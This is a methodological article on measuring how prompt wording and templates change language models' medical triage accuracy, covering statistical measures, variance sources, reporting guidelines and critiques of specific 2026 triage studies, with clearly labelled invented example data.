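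A guess about the diagnosis doesn't change the symptoms, but it adds information, much like the friend's reassurance in the ChatGPT Health vignettes. A good doctor might consider the guess and still keep the right diagnosis. It is worthwhile to test whether models give such opinions too much weight, but evaluators should report that result separately from the effect of rewording.

Unchecked rewrites can easily produce a false effect. The physician who checked the patient-style ChatGPT Health vignettes rejected eight of 60. If all eight had stayed in and changed a model's answer, the flip rate would have risen by up to 13 points, about as much as the largest effect in the table of nine changes.

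A more thorough check would take four steps:

1. One clinician lists every fact in the original that affects urgency. The list should cover when and how suddenly symptoms began, their site and severity, measurements, medical history, medicines, age and sex. It should also include symptoms the patient does not have and how sure the patient is.
2. A second clinician, who has not seen the original, makes the same list from the reworded version.
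3. They compare the lists. If a fact is missing, new or different, they correct the version or move it to a separate test of changed information.
4. Other clinicians assign a triage level to one version or the other, but never to both, as in MedPerturb.

The fourth step can catch a change of emphasis even when every listed fact stays the same. It needs many readers, because clinicians disagree even about identical text. When the MedPerturb students read the same version, their agreement was only about 0.2–0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With three readers per version, one different answer is weak evidence about a single case. It is more useful to compare, across the whole set, how often clinicians disagree when they read different versions with how often they disagree when they read the same one.

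Clinicians should finish checking the reworded questions before anyone runs the models. Otherwise, a researcher who sees a surprising answer may look harder for a fault in the question that produced it. Removing only those questions would make the model look more stable than it is.

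## How to measure prompt sensitivity and separate it from noise

Once clinicians confirm that two versions of a set of cases are equivalent, an evaluator can compare how much a model's answers differ between the versions with how much they differ between repeated runs of the same version. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses two terms from psychological testing for these comparisons. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across equivalent wordings, and test-retest reliability is consistency across repeats of one wording.

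### Six measures

Suppose a model answers N cases under K templates. Let xᵢₖ be 1 if its answer to case i under template k is correct and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under template k | Aₖ = (1/N) × Σᵢ xᵢₖ |
| Mean accuracy | Ā = (1/K) × Σₖ Aₖ |
| Standard deviation across templates | s = √[Σₖ (Aₖ − Ā)² / (K − 1)] |
| Template range | highest Aₖ − lowest Aₖ |
| Flip rate between two templates | cases with different answers / N |
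| Share correct under every template | cases with xᵢₖ = 1 for all K templates / N |

The first four measures use only the accuracy under each template. The last two need the model's answer to every case. Of the six, only the flip rate works without gold labels. With more than two templates, an evaluator can average the flip rate over all pairs of templates. The evaluator could instead count every case whose answer ever changes, but that figure rises as templates are added.

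In this invented example, accuracy stays the same while most answers change:

| Gold label | Answer under template 1 | Answer under template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | C | B |
| C | C | C |
| C | C | D |
| D | C | D |

Accuracy is 60% under both templates, so the template range is zero. But the flip rate is 80%, and only one case in five is correct under both templates. One error under template 1 is a missed emergency, while both errors under template 2 are over-triage.

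The flip rate includes run-to-run noise, so evaluators often subtract the flip rate between repeats of the same prompt, as Gourabathina and colleagues did with patients' messages. The result can understate the template's effect. Suppose a patient needs emergency care, and a new template lowers the chance that a model recommends it from 90% to 60%. Answers under the two templates will differ 42% of the time. Repeats will differ 18% of the time under the old template and 48% under the new one, an average of 33%. Subtracting leaves 9 points, although the patient's chance of getting the right advice fell by 30 points. When there are two possible answers, the excess flip rate is always the square of the change in probability (0.3² = 0.09). For important cases, it is better to run each template many times and compare the probabilities directly.

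### Right once and right every time

The share correct under every template is the strictest of the six measures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar standard to 18 current models, using 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants. The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

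Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four of four answers right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The consistent score therefore depends on how many answers must be right, so evaluators who report this score need to state that number.

The benchmark's variants can change the objects or layout in a question as well as its wording, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of wording. Kelly and colleagues also kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had failed in earlier testing, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which text-only triage does not require. The results show that a current model with a near-perfect average can still be unreliable on easy questions, but they give no estimate of how often a triage answer would change with the template.

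### Four formats and four leaders

The second experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, which gave six models the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes in four formats, provides enough data for a worked example. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the highest score for each format in bold. The last three columns apply the formulas above to the unrounded accuracies.

| Model | Original wording, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient wording, free text | Patient wording, letter | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
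|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.7 | 83.3 | 74.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 | 5.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8 | 79.2 | **81.7** | 85.8 | 81.9 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.8 | 78.3 | 77.1 | **87.5** | 80.9 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **85.8** | 78.3 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8 | 77.5 | **81.7** | 80.0 | 80.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8 | **86.7** | 80.8 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

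A different model leads in each format, with a tie for first on patient wording in free text. Under the original template, the best and worst models are 5.0 points apart. For five of the six models, the gap between their own best and worst templates is larger than that. These comparisons alone are not enough to conclude that the choice of format matters more than the choice of model, or that the original template ranks the models wrongly.

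The data are too thin for either conclusion. Under the original template, four models got 97 of 120 responses right, a fifth got 98 and Claude Opus 4.6 got 103. A single response separates second place from last. The standard error of one accuracy figure on 60 cases is

√[A × (1 − A) / N] = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 60) = 0.05, or 5 points,

which is as large as the whole gap between the models.

The published figures also show some of the run-to-run noise. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared the single run of the original wording in free text with the matching run of the original template. Those differences imply that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 78.3% in one run of the original template and 85.0% in the other, while the two runs were 1.7 points apart for each of the other five models. GPT-5.3 Instant, which had the largest range across templates, therefore also varied most when the prompt stayed the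 same.

Averaging over the formats does not produce a reliable ranking either. The six means are within 2.5 points of each other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first only because of the format with a single run. Without that format, GPT-5.4 has the highest mean.

### How large a range noise can produce

The 5-point standard error is too pessimistic for comparing templates, because every template faced the same 60 cases. A hard set of cases lowers all the scores together and largely cancels out of the differences. What matters is how often an answer was correct under one template and wrong under the other:

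standard error of the difference = √[(share of cases that changed − difference²) / N]

Correctness changed in 45 of 720 matched pairs of responses between the two letter formats, and in 90 between letter and free-text answers to the patient-style messages. If one model answers 60 cases once with each template, those rates give standard errors of 3.2 and 4.5 points for the difference in accuracy, compared with about 7 points if the two templates had used different cases.

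A template range has a further problem, which is that it grows with the number of templates even if none of them has any effect. The more scores there are, the further apart the luckiest and unluckiest will be. If each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected ranges are:

| Number of templates | Expected range from noise alone |
|---|---|
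| 2 | 3.4 points |
| 4 | 6.2 points |
| 9 | 8.9 points |
| 12 | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 15.0 points |

For the replication, the changed pairs imply noise of about 2.3–3.2 points per score, which by itself would produce an expected range of 4.7–6.5 points across four formats. The ranges for GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models are close to that. Noise alone would produce a range above 8–11.5 points only about one time in 20, so the two Claude models are borderline and GPT-5.3 Instant's 12.5-point range probably includes a real effect. These limits are rough because the second run reduces the noise in most of the scores. The 25-point range across nine START prompts is much harder to attribute to chance, because each score comes from 391 patients with ten runs apiece.

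### Four sources of variation

A single triage answer can be right or wrong for four kinds of reason:

- **Case:** some patients are harder to triage under any template, such as the one with the symptom-only asthma vignette.
- **Template:** some templates raise or lower accuracy across all cases.
- **Case by template:** a template can affect some patients more than others. In the replication, free text lowered accuracy on symptom-only DKA but not on DKA with laboratory results.
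- **Run to run:** the same prompt can produce a different answer the next time.

If the variances of these parts are σ²case, σ²template, σ²case×template and σ²run, the squared standard error of mean accuracy over N cases, K templates and R runs is:

σ²case / N + σ²template / K + σ²case×template / (N × K) + σ²run / (N × K × R)

This is a shortened version of the formula in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). The original formula also has terms for the model and the temperature setting.

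The template term is divided only by K, the number of templates. If accuracy varies across templates with a standard deviation of 3 points, an evaluation with one template has a template error of 3 points. Four templates reduce it to 3/√4 = 1.5 points, and nine reduce it to 1 point. Running the same template four times or adding cases leaves it at 3 points.

The next table compares four ways of allocating 240 responses. The variances are invented, but they sum to the total expected at about 82% accuracy. All figures are standard errors in percentage points.

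| Design | Case | Template | Case by template | Run to run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases, one template, four runs | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 60 cases, four templates, one run | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 240 cases, one template, one run | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 240 cases, each under one of four templates | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Repeated runs are the least useful way to make an average more precise. The last design, in which each case appears under only one template, gives the most precise average but cannot measure flips. To study prompt sensitivity, an evaluator needs to run every case under every template at least twice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by a model, explains that one run per combination is not enough to estimate the noise, because the noise cannot be separated from the highest-order interaction.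 That study used three runs.

The template term matters only if the result is meant to apply beyond the templates tested, so a company that will always use one fixed template can ignore it. It matters less when comparing two models, because a template that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. But templates often affect models differently, as the four leaders suggest, and that part of the effect remains in the difference.

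More data can make a one-template result more misleading. Messing had three language models judge pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people normally judge the answers, and gave each model five versions of the prompt. With 100 comparisons, the 95% intervals from one prompt and one judge contained the average over all the prompts and judges about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one prompt and judge.

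A percentage of variance can refer to single answers or to their average, and the prompt's share can be much larger in the average. Prompts explained 4.1% of the variance in single START ratings, while differences between patients explained 81%. Averaging over 391 patients divides the variance due to patients by 391 but doesn't reduce any shift that a prompt causes for all of them. If the whole 4.1% were such a shift, the choice of prompt would account for about 95% of the variance in the average rating under a single prompt.

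Messing's figures for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, describe the average. Prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates, so those templates were nearly interchangeable.

### Testing a difference between two templates

The simplest test for two templates is McNemar's, which uses only the cases answered correctly under one template and incorrectly under the other. If the templates are equally good, each of these cases has a 50% chance of favouring either one. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues found p = 0.031 for the effect of free text on each of two small Gemma models. For Gemma 3 12B, that value comes from six vignettes that all changed in the same direction, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. For Gemma 3 4B, it comes from 14 changes in one direction and 4 in the other.

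The coin-toss calculation assumes that the cases are independent. This assumption fails when an evaluator pools several models' answers to the same vignettes, or when the vignettes come in pairs from 30 scenarios, as in the ChatGPT Health test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests account for neither kind of overlap, and they plan to correct this in the journal version.

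One remedy is to bootstrap over cases:

1. Draw 30 scenarios at random from the 30, allowing repeats.
2. For each scenario drawn, take all its responses, from every model, template and run.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy between the templates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Keeping each scenario's responses together when resampling prevents a dozen changes on one scenario from being counted as a dozen independent findings. The resulting interval reflects only uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. It does not show how results would vary with other templates, and resampling four templates would estimate that poorly.

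A mixed model estimates all the parts at once. For triage, it could take the form:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + template + case + case by template

It treats the cases as a sample from a larger population and estimates how widely they vary. If an evaluator wants to compare letters with free text specifically, the template term should be a fixed difference between the two. Treating templates as a random sample makes sense only if they are interchangeable. Messing requires them to have the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. By that standard, the four formats in the replication are separate conditions, and the standard deviations in the table above describe only those four formats.

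The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also recommends mixed models. Its *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. Many runs can give a quite precise estimate of benchmark accuracy and still leave generalized accuracy very uncertain. NIST also separates inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The models it tested averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but they answered the same question more consistently on the first task than on the second. In triage, a model with 83% accuracy could handle the same 83% of patients correctly every time, or it could give every patient a 17% chance of bad advice.

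No method of analysis can make up for too few cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two templates at the usual 5% level, an evaluator needs roughly:

N = 7.84 × (share of cases that changed − difference²) / difference²

If 12.5% of cases change, as they did between letters and free text with patient wording, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 380 cases. If the same share of emergencies changed, detecting a 10-point difference in missed emergencies would take about 90 emergencies. The ChatGPT Health set has four emergencies with a gold label of D alone.

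### Evaluations with many templates

The practice of testing many templates began with general language tasks. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Sclar and colleagues found small formatting changes could shift the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 points. Sclar and colleagues proposed reporting the "performance spread", the gap between the best and worst formats, which is the same measure as the template range.

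*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using a total of about 5,000 instructions. A language model wrote most of the paraphrases and people checked them. Small edits could have opposite effects on closely related models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% but raised that of a larger one by 46%.

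They also measured how well the templates agreed on the ranking of models, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.27–0.54 on ten simple language tasks and 0.63–0.87 on 15 harder ones. On 15 of those 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates produced rankings that mostly disagreed. This is weak evidence of widespread disagreement, because 200 templates make almost 20,000 pairs, and the most extreme of so many will disagree much more than a typical pair.

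Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on its purpose. Someone building a product around one chosen prompt may care about the best template's score, while a model developer may care about robustness across all templates. But the best score is partly luck and needs to be corrected for it. If ten templates are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest will be about 4.6 points above the true value on average.

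Running every template on every case is expensive, so Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which runs a small, balanced selection of the combinations and predicts the rest. In its basic form, every template has a quality θ and every case a difficulty β:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the distribution of accuracy across 100 templates using only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. The evaluator can then report the median or the fifth percentile of accuracy. Polo and colleagues suggest the fifth percentile as a guide to the accuracy that users with little prompting skill will get.

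PromptEval would need testing before anyone used it for triage evaluations. The formula assumes that a better template helps with every case, which was not true of the two DKA vignettes. An average over many cases might still be accurate despite such errors, but predictions for single emergencies probably would not be. The reduction in model runs would also be smaller. MMLU has thousands of questions, so the responses from two full runs, divided among 100 templates, provide plenty of data for each. Two runs of 60 vignettes would provide only about one response per template.

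More recent work suggests that a modest number of templates is often enough. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that 12 templates gave about the same spread and ranking consistency as more than 100 on one set of science questions. In Messing's test on a safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) cites a method by Lior and colleagues for calculating how many repeated runs a reliable evaluation needs.

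Testing four templates can give a reasonable estimate of average accuracy but a very poor estimate of how much accuracy varies between templates. If the standard deviation across four templates is 3 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 1.7 to 11, so a small pilot can easily miss a large template effect. With 12 templates and the same standard deviation, the interval narrows to about 2.1 to 5.1.

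There is no typical effect size to plan around. In *Brittlebench* (2026), variation due to prompts persisted across model sizes and reasoning settings, and Messing attributes nearly half of the variance in performance to it. That is far more than the 2.7% on MMLU, but the studies tested different prompt changes on different benchmarks.

### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work came from the scoring. Rigid methods, such as the exact match that Mizrahi and colleagues required on their harder tasks, can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it unexpectedly. Some templates lead to such phrasing more often than others.

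To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and compared rigid scoring with a language model that judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. On the science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the rigid program could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

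Messing found the same problem with a fifth MMLU template. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Messing excluded the template. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

These results are a strong reason to check the scoring first, but they do not show that the underlying answers are stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. At least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions overall and on 48% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The models always chose their most probable next word, so run-to-run noise should account for little of this. Gains and losses largely cancelled out in the averages, as in the five-case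 example. Even when the judge scored the answers, the rankings of the four open models remained rather unstable on GPQA, with a correlation of only 0.50.

The comparison on multiple-choice questions also changed more than the scoring. The rigid method was cloze scoring, which involves no written reply, whereas the judge read text the model had generated. The large improvement could therefore partly reflect a better way of getting an answer out of the model. Neither method is always more reliable, since cloze scoring gave MedGemma a higher and less lopsided result than a program that read its replies.

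In triage, the objection explains some results but not the clearest ones. In the March experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a program read the answer letters in the same way for every wording of the case. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the asthma patient to the emergency department (D) in 5 of 5 runs with structured notes and 0 of 5 with the full patient-style message. GPT-5.2 did so in 0 of 5 runs with the notes and 4 of 5 with the message. The system prompt changed along with the wording, so the cause is uncertain, but rigid matching cannot explain why one model switched from D to C while the other switched from C to D.

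A model judge also helps less with triage than with exams. An exam judge only has to check whether the reply matches the correct answer. A triage adjudicator has to place "be seen today" on a scale that has no such level, and the replication's two adjudicators sometimes disagreed widely about the same replies. Judges can add more variation than prompts do. On the safety benchmark that Messing analysed, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%.

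An evaluator can separate a template's effect on the model's answers from its effect on scoring by saving every reply and scoring it with more than one method. If a template's accuracy changes with the scoring method, the scoring is responsible, because the replies are the same. If the accuracy gap between two templates remains under every reasonable scoring method and is larger than the gap between repeated runs of the same template, the model's answers depend on the template.

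## What a benchmark report should contain

The number of prompt templates an evaluation needs depends on what its accuracy figure is meant to show. If a hospital's triage tool puts the same hidden instructions around every patient's message, the hospital can test the tool with those instructions alone. But patients will word their messages differently, so the test still needs several equivalent wordings of each case.

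In consumer chatbots, the company writes the standing instructions and the user writes the rest of the prompt. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* is explicitly a test of products. Its stated conclusions cover only the replies that public chatbots gave during one period, not a lasting ranking of the underlying models. The ChatGPT Health test also evaluated a product, but it added instructions that few users would write, such as a 150-word limit and four lettered options.

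A claim about a model is broader, because other people will use the model in products with instructions the evaluator has never seen. The evaluator therefore has to sample templates as well as patients. A claim about "AI triage" in general also requires a sample of models.

### The case for a single template

If every model receives the same text, none gets an easier question. A team can send that text to a product every month to see whether updates have changed its answers, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. A team that chooses a single template in advance also can't pick the most favorable of several results.

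The extra work is a good reason to test only one template when people have to read the replies. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) had two specialists rate 900 replies about urological emergencies on up to eight aspects of quality. Four templates would have given them 3,600 replies to read. The extra work is a much weaker reason when the answers come in a fixed format. A team with 39,375 patients could test each of four templates on a different quarter of the patients, with no extra responses, and still measure accuracy under each template to within about a percentage point.

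A single template is enough to evaluate a product that uses only that template, and to track the product over time. It also works reasonably well for testing whether a detail such as the patient's race changes the advice. An error rate that people will quote as a property of the model needs more than one template. A single template also doesn't guarantee a fair ranking of models, because the same wording can suit one model better than another.

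### What the reporting guidelines require

The main guidelines for medical studies of language models require various kinds of prompt disclosure, in which a team publishes what it sent to the model. None clearly requires a team to test other prompts and report how the results changed.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items. Item 6a covers the model's name, version and last training date. Item 6b covers how developers built the model and does not apply to studies that only evaluate an existing one. Item 6c covers how the model generated its text, including any prompt engineering, the consistency of the outputs, and settings such as temperature. Items 9a and 9b cover how researchers designed and selected their prompts and what data they used. The checklist does not explicitly call for the full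 wording of the prompts.

Gallifant and colleagues warn that differences in prompting can skew comparisons, but they also state that TRIPOD-LLM does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. Ramaswamy and colleagues could therefore follow TRIPOD-LLM by disclosing that they used one template.

Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) present CHART, a guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They ask researchers to describe how they developed their prompts and who took part (item 5a), and to provide the prompts (5b). Item 6 covers the date and place of the queries, whether each prompt had its own chat, and the full replies. Item 9a covers "any evaluation of reproducibility", so a study without repeated runs can still comply. Their review of 137 earlier studies found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date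 of the queries or the number of prompts.

*Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2024) presents MI-CLEAR-LLM, a shorter checklist for studies of accuracy. It asks researchers to report the exact prompt, down to spaces and punctuation, and to state whether they tested prompts and whether they used any test cases to do so. The paper cites a radiology study in which the model's output changed drastically when "Calculate" became "Determine" in a request for a liver-scan category. A team that tried only "Calculate" could have followed the whole checklist without discovering this.

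In an update under the same title, Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) ask for prompts that readers can copy and paste, the number of revision rounds, and the interim versions. They also encourage authors to report failed prompts, but only teams that tried more than one prompt can do this.

REFINE, the newest of these guidelines, comes closest to requiring alternative prompts. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, list 44 items, and item 5.7 is "Performance effects of different prompt strategies and revisions". But authors can mark an item as not applicable, and those who used only one prompt would presumably do so for this item.

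| | Exact prompt | How the team developed it | Repeated runs | Results under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Not explicitly | Yes | Consistency of outputs | No |
| CHART | Yes | Yes | Only if the team did them | No |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | Yes | Yes, with interim versions | Number of attempts and how well they agreed | Encouraged if the team tried any |
| REFINE | Yes | Yes, with a version history | Number of attempts and variation in outputs | Listed, but can be marked not applicable |

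Publishing the prompt template is still valuable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could test other formats against the ChatGPT Health template only because the original team had published it.

### Two triage evaluations from 2026

The Thessaloniki study of emergency patients and the urology study each used one template, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | Thessaloniki | Urology |
|---|---|---|
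| Distinct cases | 39,375 patients | 50 vignettes |
| Models | 7 | 6 |
| Templates | 1, with detailed instructions | 1, the vignette with nothing added |
| Runs per prompt | No repeats reported | 3 |
| Triage levels | 5 | 3 |
| Accuracy, lowest to highest model | 34.2–59.4% | 80.7–94.0% |

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage* prints the Thessaloniki prompt in full. The team used it unchanged for all seven models to keep the results comparable. Each model had to give an ESI level, name a referral clinic in Greek capital letters and predict whether the patient would be admitted. If a model broke the format or named a clinic that did not exist, the team excluded that case for that model.

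These exclusions ranged from 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 in thinking mode to 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most accurate model. Counting DeepSeek's excluded cases as errors would lower its accuracy from 59.4% to 53.7%. A prompt that asked only for the triage level would probably have led to fewer exclusions, so the template may have affected which patients were included as well as how the models triaged them. The template's list of clinics includes "Pathology", apparently a literal translation of the Greek term for Internal Medicine, the name used in the results.

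With more than 35,000 patients per model, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. But that margin applies only to this one prompt, and accuracy varied by 25 points across physicians' prompts for the START disaster protocol. The Thessaloniki team also found that DeepSeek agreed with the physicians better than Gemini 2.5 did, by a statistically significant 0.015 in weighted kappa (p = 0.005). That test resampled patients but not prompts, and a different prompt could easily reverse such a small difference.

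Models with similar summary scores can also differ widely in exact agreement. DeepSeek and Gemini had almost identical kappas (0.467 and 0.465), but DeepSeek matched the physicians' exact level for 59.4% of patients and Gemini for only 43.6%. The paper gives each model's average tendency to over-triage, but no error rates by level.

The dates are unclear too. The paper says the models were used "during the study period", but the patient records end in July 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The accuracy figures also conflict. The abstract gives 61.7% for both DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4, but the results table gives 59.4% and 48.0%. Cai and colleagues repeat the 61.7% when they compare their own results with earlier work.

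The Thessaloniki figures can support a claim about how closely these chatbots, given this prompt, matched physicians at one Greek hospital, but not the paper's broader conclusion about current language models. The team acknowledges that performance depends on the prompt.

Cai and colleagues tested six chatbots in Chinese on 15 August 2026. They pasted each vignette into a new conversation, without instructions, three times per chatbot. Two urologists then sorted the replies into emergency department, outpatient visit or home. They rarely disagreed (kappa 0.991), and when they did, a third expert decided.

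This is a sensible template for testing products, because it adds nothing that a patient wouldn't write. The overall accuracy of 89.1% describes how these six websites handled 50 messages on one day. It does not show how they would handle the same cases if they were worded differently, because each case appears in only one wording. Some vignettes contain reassuring remarks or present the facts in an unusual order, but the effect of these features is unknown because there is no matching version of the same case without them. Cai and colleagues list the fixed prompt among their limitations.

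The repeated runs show how stable the advice was. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the same level in all three replies for 78% of vignettes, and Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, did so for 96%. Claude missed an emergency in five responses across three vignettes, so its advice changed between runs for at least two of those three patients.

Results for each triage level are also more informative than the overall accuracy of 89.1%. The chatbots recommended the emergency department in 444 of 450 responses to emergencies. In 87 of the study's 98 errors, they confused an outpatient visit with staying at home. Accuracy on the home cases ranged from 51.5% to 87.9% across the chatbots, so overall accuracy would have been lower if the test had included more of these cases.

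### A model report

A report on a model's general ability to triage needs more than either study provides. The following results paragraph and tables use invented data:

> Model M (version of 3 November 2026, used through the API with default settings and no system prompt) triaged 200 distinct cases, 50 at each level, on 16–18 November 2026. Three physicians set the gold labels. Clinicians and patients wrote 14 templates. Before running any test case, the team drew six at random, three requiring a letter answer and three allowing free text. The model answered every case twice under each of the six templates, giving 2,400 responses. Mean accuracy was 81.5% for letter answers, with a range of 2.5 points across templates, and 78.7% for free text, with a range of 5.0 points. With letter answers, the model under-triaged 8.7% of emergencies (95% interval 3–16%), and with free text it under-triaged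 18.7% (10–29%). Two physicians scored the free-text answers separately, and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 11% of free-text answers overall and 18% of those for emergencies. Emergency under-triage in free text was 14.3% by one physician's scoring and 23.0% by the other's. Repeating the same prompt changed the triage level in 6% of cases. The supplement contains all 14 templates and every response.

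| Template | Text after the patient's message |
|---|---|
| L1 | How soon do I need care? Reply with one letter only. [Options, A to D] |
| L2 | Which of these should I do? Give the letter, then one sentence explaining why. [Options, A to D] |
| L3 | How soon do I need care? Reply with one letter only. [Options, D to A] |
| F1 | Nothing added |
| F2 | How soon do I need care? |
| F3 | Tell me in one sentence where to go and how soon. Then explain. |

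Options A to D are the four levels of the ChatGPT Health test, from staying at home (A) to the emergency department (D).

The next table gives accuracy and the share of responses at each gold-label level that were under-triaged or over-triaged, all in percent:

| Template | Accuracy | A: over | B: under | B: over | C: under | C: over | D: under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 81.0 | 30 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
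| L2 | 83.0 | 26 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| L3 | 80.5 | 34 | 3 | 13 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| **Letter mean** | **81.5** | **30.0** | **4.0** | **10.7** | **8.0** | **12.7** | **8.7** |
| F1 | 76.0 | 36 | 2 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 26 |
| F2 | 79.0 | 30 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| F3 | 81.0 | 28 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| **Free-text mean** | **78.7** | **31.3** | **3.0** | **12.3** | **9.0** | **11.0** | **18.7** |

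A one-number report of the same data might be:

> Model M triaged patients with 83% accuracy.

The 83% figure is correct for template L2, but a reader would not know that it was the best of six results, or that the model missed 6% to 26% of emergencies depending on the template. L3 and F2 differ by only 1.5 points in accuracy, yet the model missed 6% of emergencies under L3 and 20% under F2. A company building a chatbot that answers in prose would need the free-text results, because the 83% comes from a format it won't use.

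The full report also shows what remains uncertain. The intervals are wide because there are still only fifty emergencies, and the free-text emergency rate varies by almost nine points depending on the choice of physician. F3 looks like the best of the free-text templates, but a company that picks it based on this table should test it again on new cases.

### Choosing a prompt on the test cases

The best score among many prompts tried on the test cases is partly luck, and unequal effort can turn that luck into a false lead over another model. Suppose two models are equally good, and a team tries 20 prompts on its own model but only one on a rival. Suppose also that the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that chance adds an error to each score with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of

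√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points,

and the best of 20 will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The team's model will therefore appear to lead by about 7.9 points. On new cases the lead will shrink to about 4 points, because half of it was luck. The remaining 4 points are real, but they come from the search for a better prompt, and the rival would probably have gained as much from the same search.

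Giving every model the same prompt can still favor one of them if the team developed the prompt on that model. In the ChatGPT Health replication, the long clinician-style instruction put GPT-5.3 Instant 23 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had led by almost 7 points without it. The samples were small, but a team that had written the instruction for GPT-5.3 Instant and tested both models only with it would have reported only the 23-point lead.

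Testing the chosen prompt on new cases removes any advantage it gained by chance during selection. Mese and colleagues define testing as a single evaluation on unseen data, with no design choices based on the results. The 2025 checklist by Park and colleagues includes an example from liver MRI, in which radiologists wrote 160 fictitious reports. The team used 20 to develop its prompts and 140 to test them, then added 72 genuine reports as an external test.

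Keeping the test cases separate is not quite enough if the person writing the prompt has seen them. The writer may favour wording that suits those cases without ever running them, which Park and colleagues call indirect leakage. They recommend that authors state whether the prompt developers were blinded to the test data. In the 2024 version of the checklist, Park and colleagues warn of a similar problem with repeated runs, because a team that doesn't explain how it combined several answers may have picked the most favourable ones.

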